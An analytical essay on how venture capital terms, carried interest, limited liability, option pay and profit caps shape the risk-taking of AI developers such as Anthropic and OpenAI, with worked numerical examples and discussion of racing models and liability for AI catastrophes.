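A venture firm raises a fund from large institutions, such as pension funds and university endowments, and spreads the money across many startups. It gets the money back when another company buys a startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. Broughman and Wansley use data from an institution that had invested in many such funds. Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the data. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns, a pattern known as power-law returns. The best investment in a successful fund returned about 20 times its cost, and in the most successful funds it returned about 70 times. Those top funds also had more losing investments than other funds.

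Suppose a fund divides its money equally among 20 startups. The fund triples if 19 fail and one returns 60 times its cost, but only doubles if all 20 double in value. Rescuing one failure so that it returned its cost would add 5% of the fund's original size, while raising the winner's return from 60 to 80 times its cost would add 100%. A manager with limited time therefore has good reason to ignore companies heading for modest success.

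The pattern may have become more extreme. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Are Making Other AI Bets Feel Like Second Prize*, the investment firm Commonfund found that the top 1% of venture exits (sales and stock market listings) since 2023 made up about 80% of the total value, or about 45% without the rocket company SpaceX. This figure isn't directly comparable with Dixon's, because it measures how large the companies were, and an investor who buys into a huge company late may earn only a small multiple of what they put in.

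### Carried interest

Venture managers typically receive a yearly fee of 2% of the fund and carried interest, a share of its profits that is usually 20%. If investors put C into the fund and get F back before the manager's share, the carried interest is

0.2 × max(F − C, 0).

This is a fifth of a call option on the whole fund, with the investors' original money as the exercise price.

For example, suppose a manager with a $1 billion fund can choose between investments that are certain to return $1.2 billion and investments with an even chance of returning $2.2 billion or nothing. The risky choice returns less on average, $1.1 billion, but it raises the manager's expected carried interest from $40 million to $120 million. The investors' expected return falls from $1.16 billion to $980 million.

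Broughman and Wansley mention a lawsuit over the software company Good Technology, in which shareholders claimed that the venture capitalists on its board had refused a stock market listing because it would not have earned them carried interest. The board held out for a better deal but never got one.

Carried interest gives fund managers only a limited incentive to gamble on any one company, because it usually depends on the whole fund's profit, and a single startup may barely change that total. Once a fund is well into profit, the manager gets a fifth of any further gain and bears a fifth of any loss, so carried interest works like ordinary ownership rather than an option. A manager who loses the whole fund may also find it hard to raise another.

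### Why founders are more cautious

Pension funds and endowments usually put only a small part of their money into venture capital, so the failure of one startup hardly affects them. A founder often has most of their wealth and several years of work in one company. Broughman and Wansley cite research finding that about three quarters of founders of venture-backed companies receive nothing when their investors exit.

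Broughman and Wansley think that venture investors are more inclined to gamble than founders, since only the investors can spread their risk. Earlier scholars of venture capital noticed that a founder's shares resemble an option, so they feared that founders would gamble and expected the investors on the board to restrain them.

Their model shows how investors could overcome a founder's caution. A startup needs $20 million and raises it in two rounds of $10 million. After the first round, the founder chooses a low-risk or a high-risk strategy. The startup then has good or bad luck, with equal chances, once before the second round and once after it, and is finally sold. Investors care only about their average return, and they compete until they expect only to break even.

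The founder is risk-averse and values a payout at its square root, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. An even chance of $100 million or nothing is worth the same to her as a guaranteed $25 million.

The table shows the sale price and the founder's payout, in millions of dollars, for four equally likely outcomes. The payouts do not subtract the percentage that first-round investors take, but this does not affect her choice of strategy because it reduces all the payouts within each type of deal in the same proportion.

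| | Bad luck twice | Bad, then good | Good, then bad | Good luck twice | Average | Value to founder (average square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price, low-risk | 12 | 25 | 20 | 75 | 33 | |
| Sale price, high-risk | 0 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 50 | |
| Founder, common stock, low-risk | 5.5 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 59.2 | 23 | 4.4 |
| Founder, common stock, high-risk | 0 | 30 | 0 | 130 | 40 | 4.2 |
| Founder, preferred stock, low-risk | 0 | 5 | 0 | 55 | 15 | 2.4 |
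| Founder, preferred stock, high-risk | 0 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 35 | 3.9 |

If the investors buy common stock, the same kind of share the founder holds, she chooses the low-risk strategy. It pays her $17 million less on average, but she gets something in every case.

Venture capitalists usually buy preferred stock instead, which carries a liquidation preference, the right to be repaid before founders and employees when the company is sold or wound up. In the model, the investors hold participating preferred stock, so they collect the first $20 million of the sale price and then also take a percentage of the rest. The low-risk strategy now pays the founder nothing when the second stage goes badly, just like the high-risk one. She therefore picks the high-risk strategy, which pays more when things go well.

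The liquidation preference acts here like the debt in the option comparison, because the founder is paid only if the company sells for more than $20 million. Unlike ordinary lenders, though, these investors also share the gains above that amount. They want the high-risk strategy because it makes the company worth more on average.

The result depends on the numbers, as Broughman and Wansley acknowledge, and on the type of preferred stock. With the more conventional convertible preferred stock, investors must choose between taking their money back and converting to common stock. If they paid $20 million for 40% of the company, they would convert if it sold for more than $50 million. A certain sale at $50 million would give the founder $30 million, but an even chance of a sale at $40 million or $60 million would give her $20 million or $36 million, an average of $28 million. Near the point of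 conversion, this kind of stock can therefore discourage founders from taking risks. Broughman and Wansley think the difference matters little in most cases, because founders still get nothing from a poor sale and do best from an enormous one.

### What the investors offer in return

Preferred stock makes the founder willing to gamble, but it also makes her bear more risk. After the first-round investors take their percentage, her expected payout is $30 million, which she values no more than a guaranteed $12.7 million. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors make up for this with an informal bargain in which the founder pursues the strategy they want and they protect her from some of its consequences.

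The most important protection is an early sale of some of her shares. In the model, the investors buy $2 million of her stock at a fair price if the first stage goes well. Her average payout remains $30 million, but she now has $2 million even if the second stage goes badly, which makes the deal worth about $2.5 million more to her. The investors can also use the sale as a reward, because they decide whether to buy after seeing which strategy she chose.

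Such sales seem to be common. One Silicon Valley lawyer estimated that founders sell some shares in half of all first and second major funding rounds. Larger sales are a risk for investors, because a founder with less at stake may not work as hard.

Investors can also promise not to replace the founder. The share of companies whose boards were controlled by investors after the first major round fell from 37.3% in 2002 to 10.1% in 2017. A study from the 1990s found that 40% of founders serving as chief executive had lost that job within forty months. Another study put the figure at about 15% within four years for companies first funded between 2004 and 2014. The two studies used different samples, and competition for promising startups may explain part of the change.

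If the company fails, the investors can arrange a soft landing for the founder. They might find a larger company to hire her and her staff, introduce her to another employer or finance her next startup. These promises are hard to write into a contract, so their value depends on the investors' reputation. Broughman and Wansley report that venture capitalists rarely sue or publicly criticise founders, which helps to preserve that reputation.

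### From business failure to catastrophe

In Broughman and Wansley's model, the high-risk strategy raises the company's average value from $33 million to $50 million. The founder's caution would waste that extra $17 million, and the preferred stock prevents this. The model therefore does not show that venture capitalists make companies take bad risks. In Jensen and Meckling's risk-shifting, by contrast, owners could gain from a project that was worth less in total. Broughman and Wansley deliberately study the case where the gamble has the higher average value, because large successes produce so much of venture investors' profit.

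The worst outcome in the model is a company worth nothing, so to represent a catastrophe we have to add harm to outsiders. Suppose the high-risk strategy did $100 million of damage whenever the company failed, which happens half the time. The expected harm would be $50 million, which would cancel out the company's average value under that strategy, while the low-risk strategy would still be worth $33 million. But the founder and the investors would make the same choice as before, because once the company is worth nothing, they lose nothing more if it also harms millions of people.

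Broughman and Wansley recognise this in their conclusion, where they say that some risks will fall on others because the companies that created them cannot pay. They add that some risks will appear only after the venture capitalists have sold their shares. (If buyers foresaw the danger, they would pay less for the shares, so the sellers would still bear some of it.)

Adding harm to the model requires assuming that the strategy with the bigger prize is also more dangerous for other people, which need not be true. A developer that spends everything on an untried way of training models takes a huge financial risk, but the most likely bad result is a useless model. Cutting months from safety testing to beat a rival fits the assumption better. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a venture capitalist, advises fast-growing startups to "let fires burn" and deal first with whatever could damage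 or kill the business soonest. This is a reasonable way to protect a small company, but it gives the lowest priority to dangers that threaten only outsiders.

A company that causes a catastrophe is also less likely to have been worthless beforehand than one whose business fails. A developer whose model could do enormous damage may well be very valuable already, in which case a catastrophe would cost its investors a great deal.

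Diversification is also a poor reason to tolerate a catastrophe. A pension fund can absorb the loss of a failed startup because the failure does not affect its other investments, but a disaster large enough to damage the economy would reduce the value of nearly everything the fund owns. However, it is the venture manager, not the pension fund, who sits on the startup's board, and the manager earns carried interest on a much narrower set of companies.

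### Who finances AI developers

Anthropic, which plans to sell shares to the public in November 2026, has some backers that fit the venture model well. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists Menlo Ventures, which had invested $1 billion since 2023 and held a stake worth more than $14 billion, and Spark Capital, whose $777 million had become $7 billion. If Menlo's managers receive the usual 20% of profits, their share of that gain would be about $2.6 billion, and they would lose about $280 million of it if the stake fell by a tenth. They therefore have a lot to protect, provided the rest of the fund is not deep in loss.

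The largest disclosed shareholders are cloud companies. Amazon was due to own 14.7% after the listing and Google's parent, Alphabet, 13.7%. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, had invested about $4.5 billion, and the chip companies Nvidia and AMD were among seven technology firms buying another $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Amazon and Alphabet invest their own money, so they earn no carried interest. Amazon's stake was worth roughly 5% of its own market value, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon could survive losing that investment, but it does not need one very large success to make up for a portfolio of failures.

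Amazon's gains on Anthropic are large enough for its managers to care about. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing its holdings after a funding round.

Cloud companies also make money from Anthropic as a customer. In April 2026 Amazon promised to invest up to another $25 billion, with $5 billion upfront and the rest depending on milestones. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic promised in return to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, which is at least $4 of sales for every dollar of new investment. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through the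 two companies, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

A supplier in this position wants a customer that keeps growing and pays its bills for ten years. It gains less than a venture fund from a gamble that might end the relationship. But it gains from larger training runs and wider use of the models, so it still pushes a developer to expand. That could be dangerous if larger models are harder to control.

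### Less room to multiply, but huge bills

The top of Anthropic's price range would value the company at about $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable. A hundredfold return from there would make it worth $140 trillion, more than the world's annual output. A new investor might hope to triple their money, and would need at least a one-in-three chance of success to break even, whereas an investor who expects a success to return 60 times their money needs only a one-in-60 chance. Late investors in the leading developers therefore have much less reason to accept a high chance of failure than early investors in a startup.

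The power law in venture returns may still put strong pressure on smaller developers to take risks. Commonfund's analysis suggests that managers whose fund invested in neither OpenAI nor Anthropic may find even their successful AI companies disappointing by comparison. These managers would have the strongest reason to back a rival willing to gamble on overtaking the two firms.

Liquidation preferences also matter less at this size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion. Even if investors had a right to get all of that back first, it would be only a tenth of a $1.4 trillion valuation, whereas the preference in the model was 40% of the high-risk strategy's average value. The value of a founder's share in such a company rises and falls almost in proportion to the value of the company. Preferred stock usually converts to common stock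 when a company lists, which removes the preference.

Some unusual claims would remain after the planned listing. Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. It would still hold some of them, and if it converted them all it would own 23.8% of the company. Because they are debt, the notes offer some of the protection of a liquidation preference. Mowshowitz treats them as effectively shares, because the stock has become so valuable that Amazon would gain far more by converting than by seeking repayment.

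Anthropic's contracts for computing power, however, give its owners more reason to take risks. Reuters reported long-term commitments of more than $417 billion by early 2026, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion by October. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Broughman and Wansley note that a startup with heavy early losses must become extremely profitable to recover them, which makes modest success less attractive to its founders. Large commitments have a similar effect. If growth slowed sharply, Anthropic might struggle to pay for computers it no longer needed, and its owners would find a risky attempt to restore growth more attractive than they do today.

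Venture capitalists have the most power over a startup when it will soon run out of money and they can refuse to supply more. Anthropic does not currently depend on new investment. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It will probably need more capital to build at the scale it plans, but it has enough money to turn down an investor who wants it to release a model early.

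### Founders who need no protection

Investors also have little formal power to direct Anthropic. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company they own, and a separate trust elects most of the board. The founders' special share gives them no money, and according to Legal 500, they added it in a later draft of the prospectus.

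In Broughman and Wansley's model, investors offer founders job security in exchange for risk-taking. Anthropic's founders have written much of that security into the company's rules, so they can keep their votes whether or not they take the risks investors want. This considerably weakens the pressure from investors, although it would not restrain founders who wanted to race for their own reasons.

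Early share sales can make people at an AI company more willing to gamble. Suppose a founder with the same square-root preferences has all her wealth, $100 million, in company stock, and a gamble would either triple the stock's value or make it worthless. She accepts only if the chance of success is at least 58%. If she has already sold half her stock for cash, she accepts at 42%, because failure would leave her with $50 million. Limited liability protects that money even if the failure harms other people. Selling all her stock would remove her financial interest in the gamble, so the effect is greatest for someone who sells enough to feel safe and keeps enough to gain from success.

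Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have sold shares to investors while the companies were still private. In Anthropic's public offering, unnamed existing shareholders planned to sell another 23.6 million shares, worth up to $1.8 billion. Each of the seven founders was listed with more than 240 million shares, including some stock options, worth roughly $17 billion to $19 billion at the offering price. A soft landing or a small early sale would hardly change the founders' decisions, because they could lose most of their wealth and still be billionaires, and more wealth would not change their lives much either.

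### Owning stakes in rivals

Some investors have money in more than one leading developer. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Storyboard18's *Anthropic prepares for 2026 IPO as AI rivalry intensifies* (2025) reports. An investor with equally valuable stakes in two rivals gains nothing when one takes $10 billion of value from the other, and it would lose on both if a disaster at one led governments to restrict the whole industry. Such an investor should want less racing than one with a stake in only one of the companies, though it can also more easily tolerate either company's failure.

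Alphabet has a weaker reason for restraint. It trains its own Gemini models, and its stake in Anthropic returns less than 14 cents for every dollar of value that Anthropic takes from it, so it still has most of the usual financial incentive to race.

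## The view that the shape of the payoff explains little

There are several reasons to doubt that limited losses and option-like pay explain much of the risk that AI companies take. A company such as Alphabet would want to beat its competitors even if its shareholders were liable for all the harm it did. The owners of a very valuable company have a lot to lose, and pay in options can make a manager more cautious. In the worst disaster, the owners would die along with everyone else.

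### Owners with a lot to lose

A share behaves like an option only if the company's assets might fall below what it owes. When a company is worth far more than its debts, and most of that worth is franchise value (the value of its expected future profits), its owners lose a great deal if a disaster closes it. The prospect of that loss deters them from risking a disaster, even if victims could never collect the lost value as compensation.

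To see how much protection this gives, take an owner who cares only about the average result and holds shares in a debt-free company worth W. A shortcut would raise the company's value by a proportion g, but it has a chance p of ruining the company. On average the company is then worth (1 − p)(1 + g)W, which is more than W whenever

p < g/(1 + g).

The owner would accept up to a 33% chance of ruin for a 50% gain, and just under a 2% chance for a 2% gain. W does not appear in the formula, so the owners of a $1.5 trillion company are as willing to risk everything for a 2% gain as the owners of a $1.5 billion company. Franchise value makes owners more careful only if the prize does not grow with the company. The table shows the case where the prize is fixed at $30 billion.

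| Value of the company | Highest chance of ruin its owners would accept for $30 billion |
|---|---|
| $30 billion | 50% |
| $300 billion | 9.1% |
| $1.5 trillion | 2.0% |
| $5 trillion | 0.6% |

If ruin meant a disaster that did $5 trillion of harm, society would break even at about a 0.6% chance of ruin. The owners of the $1.5 trillion company would accept more than three times as much risk as they should, and the owners of the $30 billion company more than 80 times as much. Franchise value removes most of the distortion in this example, but the remaining distortion is still large when the harm is in the trillions.

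Small risks also add up. Suppose a company takes a series of shortcuts, each offering a 2% gain at break-even odds. After 35 of them, it will have doubled in value if it has survived, but it had only a 50% chance of surviving. An owner who cares only about the average outcome would not mind, but a more cautious one would stop sooner. The founder in the venture capital example, who values money at its square root, would accept at most a 1% chance of ruin for a 2% gain if all her wealth were in the company.

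All of this assumes that a disaster would ruin the company responsible. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives reasons why it might not. Someone whose bank login is stolen by a criminal may never learn that an AI model was involved, and judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think enormous liability is unfair. If only half of disasters ruined the company, its owners would accept twice the risk of a disaster, or almost 4% for a 2% gain.

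A company with a valuable franchise can also protect it by learning less about its own products. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. An internal study that finds a danger could help the company fix it, but it could also help a future plaintiff prove negligence. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is inadequate on its own, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate properly. Owners with more to lose might be more inclined to avoid creating evidence that a plaintiff could use.

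### Why options can make a manager cautious

Pay with a floor and no ceiling does not always make risk-averse managers take more risk. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, worked out the best investment strategy for a risk-averse manager who holds a call option on the assets he controls. A venture capitalist with carried interest is in roughly this position. The manager sometimes chooses less volatile investments than he would with his own money, and giving him more options makes him reduce volatility further.

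Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, draw on Stephen Ross's 2004 work to explain why. Options have a convexity effect, which lets the manager gain from wider swings in the share price, but they also have a magnification effect. They tie more of the manager's wealth to the share price, so each rise or fall matters more to him, and a risk-averse manager may try to make the price steadier.

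Suppose a manager has $1 million in savings and options to buy shares at $100. The share price is $120, and he can leave it there or take a gamble that is equally likely to move it to $150 or $90. The gamble does not change the average share price, but it raises the average payoff of each option from $20 to $25, which is the convexity effect. The table shows what the gamble is worth to him if his utility is the square root of his total wealth.

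| Number of options | Payoff without the gamble | Payoff with the gamble | What the gamble is worth to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 or nothing | A gain of about $37,000 |
| 200,000 | $4 million | $10 million or nothing | A loss of about $342,000 |

He takes the gamble if he has 10,000 options, because his savings matter more to him than the options do. But he refuses it if he has 200,000 options, even though it would raise his average payoff by $1 million, because most of his wealth is then at stake.

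If the share price has instead fallen to $60, the options will pay nothing unless it recovers, so even a very cautious manager can gamble on a recovery without losing anything on the options. Carpenter found that the volatility the manager chooses rises without limit as the assets' value approaches zero. The same pay package could therefore make executives careful at a developer that is doing well and reckless at one that is falling behind.

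Shue and Townsend estimated that a 10% increase in new options led to a 2.8% to 4.2% increase in the volatility of a company's shares, mostly because the company borrowed more. This suggests that the convexity effect is usually the stronger of the two, at least for the chief executives of large listed companies.

The example also leaves out the kind of risk that matters most for AI, which is a small chance of losing everything rather than an even chance of gaining or losing a lot. Suppose the manager with 200,000 options could take a shortcut that would raise the share price from $120 to $122 but might ruin the company. If it worked, his options would pay $4.4 million instead of $4 million, a gain of 10%, while an ordinary shareholder would gain less than 2%. If the company failed, each share would lose $120, but each option would lose only $20. The manager would accept a 6.6% chance of ruin,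 although he refused the earlier gamble. A shareholder who cared only about the average outcome would accept no more than 1.6%.

So options can make the same person nervous about ordinary swings in the share price and too relaxed about a small risk of disaster. This effect becomes minor once the share price is many times the exercise price. Options that a leading AI developer granted years ago have probably reached that point, so the effect is more likely to matter for recent recruits and for executives at less successful companies.

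### Disasters that leave no courts

Some people fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. If it did, the owners would die too, and no court would be left to order anyone to pay. Making shareholders liable for all the damage would therefore not change what they stood to lose from such a disaster. Trout makes a similar point about existential risks, meaning risks that humanity will end or its prospects will be permanently ruined. After such a catastrophe, nobody could hold the developer or its insurer to account, and the government could not pay either.

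This seems right, and it means limited liability cannot be what makes owners willing to risk extinction. They might underestimate the danger, expect a rival to build the same system anyway, or think the possible benefits are worth it. But an owner who gave full weight to his own death would still leave out most of the harm. If he accepted a 1% chance of dying in return for enormous wealth, he would impose the same chance on about eight billion other people who had not agreed to it, which amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. This harm to others is much larger than in any ordinary accident, but company law does not cause the owner to ignore it.

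Many possible disasters would leave the courts working and the owners alive. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers asking a model to write a computer worm as a test of its abilities. The worm escapes and spreads to millions of machines around the world. The developer's shareholders would still have their houses and savings, and whether the victims could claim them would depend on the law. The same might be true after a pandemic that killed millions of people.

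How much the objection matters therefore depends on how the risk divides between the two kinds of disaster. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion runs a 2% risk of catastrophe. If nine tenths of that risk is of a $5 trillion disaster that the courts survive, and the rest is of extinction, full liability would raise the shareholders' expected loss from the survivable disaster from $27 billion to $90 billion. If only a tenth of the risk is survivable, the increase is from $3 billion to $10 billion. Someone who thinks that nearly all the danger from AI is of extinction should expect little from reforms to limited liability. (Some disasters would fall in between, for instance if a few owners survived but no government was left to enforce a judgment. For this purpose they are like extinction.)

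A company that improves its control over its models because it fears being sued over a computer worm might also make a worse disaster less likely. Liability might therefore somewhat reduce even the risk of extinction, but this reasoning would fail if the most dangerous systems needed safeguards that were useless against ordinary accidents.

Trout's advance fee avoids this problem, but he points out that governments lack one of their usual motives for imposing it. A government that expects to pay for disaster relief can save money by making the industry contribute beforehand. It will never have to pay for relief after an extinction, so it would have to act out of concern for people's lives rather than its own budget.

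### Racing without limited liability

Competition can also lead companies to neglect safety even when their owners bear the losses themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

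A team gets 1 if it builds a safe system and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe system first, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. Capability varies at random between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Consider the case where no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. When a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, it gains a slightly better chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster slightly more likely if it wins. With n teams, these two effects balance when

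s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, so that e = 0.5, they would choose complete safety.

Nothing in this model limits a team's losses. Every team gets zero after a disaster, the worst result it can have, and the teams still take the risk because they would also hate to see a rival win. Better information does not make them safer. If the two teams in the first example learn how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team with a narrow lead now knows it has to cut corners on safety.

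Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and agreeing on common aims. Changing shareholders' liability would do none of these things. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that one careless developer could weaken the others' reasons to be careful.

Limited liability can still make a race more dangerous. Suppose a disaster takes away only half of what a team would have had from success, because the rest of the harm falls on strangers. Each team then has half as much reason to avoid a disaster, but just as much reason to win. The equilibrium safety level falls to s = μ/(2en), so the two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 choose a safety level of one quarter, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Making owners bear the full loss would bring it back to 50%, which would be a large improvement but still an unacceptable risk.

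We can learn little about real companies from the numbers. The model has a single race with one winner, whereas AI developers release new AI systems repeatedly and several of them can make money at once. It also assumes that every bit of safety slows a team down, although customers will pay for some kinds of reliability. But the main conclusion, that full liability would not be enough, requires only that winning is worth a lot and that cutting corners helps a company win.

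### What limited liability is good for

Even if limited liability encourages some dangerous choices, abolishing it might do more harm than good. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) give the classic economic defence in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*. Investors can lose only what they put in, so they need to spend less time watching the managers and, as Jensen and Meckling also noted, one another.

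Limited liability also makes shares easy to trade. Without it, a share would be worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, since creditors would be more likely to pursue the rich shareholder for the company's debts. Shares would no longer have a single market price that reflected what investors knew about the company. Takeovers would also be harder, because someone who buys a badly run company is usually richer than the people selling and would take on a larger risk. Managers would then have less reason to fear that a buyer might replace them.

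The benefit of limited liability most relevant to AI is that it helps finance risky innovation. Without it, an investor could lose everything they owned through any one company, so spreading money across many companies would increase the risk. Investors would hold fewer companies and would want managers to reject uncertain projects, such as new products, even when the expected profit was good. Easterbrook and Fischel count every such rejection as a loss to society, because they treat any project with a positive expected value as a good use of capital.

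That last step holds only if the company pays for the harm it does. If a project would earn the $1.5 trillion company $30 billion but carries a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, its expected value is $15 billion to the owners and minus $20 billion to everyone together. In that case, an investor's reluctance to finance the project would be useful.

Much of the defence is about contracts. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that if the law did not provide limited liability, companies would write it into their agreements, and that lenders benefit from it too. This is plausible when the creditor is a bank, but a company has no agreement with the strangers it might injure. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that these involuntary creditors bear some risk without compensation, but they think this risk is small because companies have their own reasons to buy insurance. That may be true of factory accidents,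 but it is much less convincing for a disaster that would cost several times what the company is worth, since the owners would be paying premiums mainly to protect other people.

Removing limited liability only for harm to strangers would also preserve some of its benefits. A bank would still have no claim on the shareholders' savings, and under Hansmann and Kraakman's proportional rule the shareholders would not need to watch one another. Easterbrook and Fischel themselves observe that futures markets work even though investors regularly risk more than they put in, with brokers and clearing houses guaranteeing the payments.

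The worry about finance remains, however. Under the proportional rule, a pension fund with 1% of the $1.5 trillion company would owe $35 billion after a $5 trillion disaster, even though it probably had no say in how the company trained its models. Many such funds would refuse to hold the shares, and some useful as well as dangerous AI development would lose its funding. This is a good argument for LoPucki's narrower proposal, which would exempt passive investors.

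## The view that mission-driven company forms weaken the incentive

A company can change its owners' incentives through its own rules, without waiting for lawmakers to change shareholder liability. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried this because they needed investors' money but did not want investors' profits to determine how they developed AI. OpenAI capped its investors' returns. Both companies also gave power over the board to people chosen for their commitment to a mission, most of whom would not profit from the company's success.

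### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that relied on donations. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes. A profit cap limited what each holder could receive, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. First-round investors, who included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation (Fortune, 2019), could receive up to 100 times what they put in. If one of these investors put in $10 million and its share of the profits came to $3 billion, it would receive $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

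The legal scholar Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, finds two purposes for the cap in OpenAI's statements, which were to spread the wealth from AI widely and to give investors and employees less reason to put profit ahead of safety. On the first purpose, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of a later restructuring, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in 2020 that a successful OpenAI might capture all the future value in the universe, and that it would not be okay for one group of investors to have that.

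To see how a cap could do this, suppose a company can choose between a strategy that is certain to return $20 per dollar invested and a gamble with a 10% chance of returning $500 per dollar and a 90% chance of returning nothing.

| | Sure return | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor without a cap | $20 | $500 | $0 | $50 |
| Investor with a cap of 100 | $20 | $100 | $0 | $10 |
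| Nonprofit, with a cap of 100 | $0 | $400 | $0 | $40 |

Without a cap, the investor prefers the gamble, which is worth $50 on average, to the sure return of $20. With a cap of 100, the investor prefers the sure return, because the cap removes four fifths of the prize and lowers the gamble's average value to $10, but leaves the sure return unchanged. The same is true of any cap below 200, while the investor would still prefer the gamble under a higher cap.

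A cap of 100 times the investment is very high for an ordinary startup. In Broughman and Wansley's data, even the best investment in the most successful venture funds returned only about 70 times its cost. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) compared the cap to the returns from investing early in an outstanding startup. The cap would matter mainly if OpenAI became far more valuable than other successful startups, which was the case its founders had in mind.

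Later investors accepted lower caps. OpenAI negotiated them separately with each investor, and according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. With a cap of 9, the investor in the example would get $9 from the sure return and an average of 90 cents from the gamble.

### The nonprofit's claim

The $400 that the cap takes from the investor goes to the nonprofit. If V is the return on a dollar of investment, the investor gets V or 100, whichever is smaller, and the nonprofit gets

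max(V − 100, 0).

The nonprofit's payoff is that of a call option with an exercise price of 100, so it now holds the more convex claim. An investor without a cap would prefer the gamble only if it had at least a 4% chance of success. A nonprofit trying to maximize its money would prefer the gamble at any chance above zero, since the sure return pays it nothing.

The cap therefore restrains the company only if the nonprofit's directors do not try to maximise its income. They may find that hard, because they can always think of good uses for more money. If they believed the $400 could save many lives, they might favour the gamble for unselfish reasons.

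OpenAI's 2019 rules were meant to keep financial interests from influencing these decisions. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organisation's principles. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) reports that a later agreement advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

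OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritise safety. This promise addresses the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where teams cut corners because they would hate to see a rival win. A nonprofit board could agree to such a merger much more easily than a board that shareholders elect. But the promise would help only if a rival had values close enough to OpenAI's and also wanted to merge.

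Microsoft, which became OpenAI's largest outside investor, faced another limit. Its licences did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft therefore had less to gain from OpenAI winning a race to AGI, though it had a strong reason to dispute any announcement that OpenAI had reached it.

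### What the cap leaves unchanged

The cap on returns doesn't change the most that investors can lose. An investor who put in a dollar loses only that dollar if the company fails, whether or not it first does $5 trillion of damage.

The cap may also do nothing to discourage a dangerous shortcut. Suppose the company is on course to return $20 per dollar invested, and a shortcut would raise this to $30 but carries a 10% chance of a disaster that ruins the company. The shortcut returns $27 on average, so the investor wants it, and a cap of $100 per dollar is too high to change that. If the company is instead on course to return $150, the investor already gets the maximum of $100 and has nothing to gain from the extra risk. A high cap therefore does little to make investors more careful until the company is enormously successful.

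Weiss worries that a cap on investors' payouts could turn them against safety measures. In his example, two investors each own half of a startup worth $100 million, and one investor's payout is capped at $50 million. A safety feature has an even chance of raising the startup's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. The uncapped investor would gain $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. The capped investor would get $50 million in the good case and $45 million in the bad one, an average loss of $2.5 million, and would oppose the feature unless they cared enough about its benefit to society.

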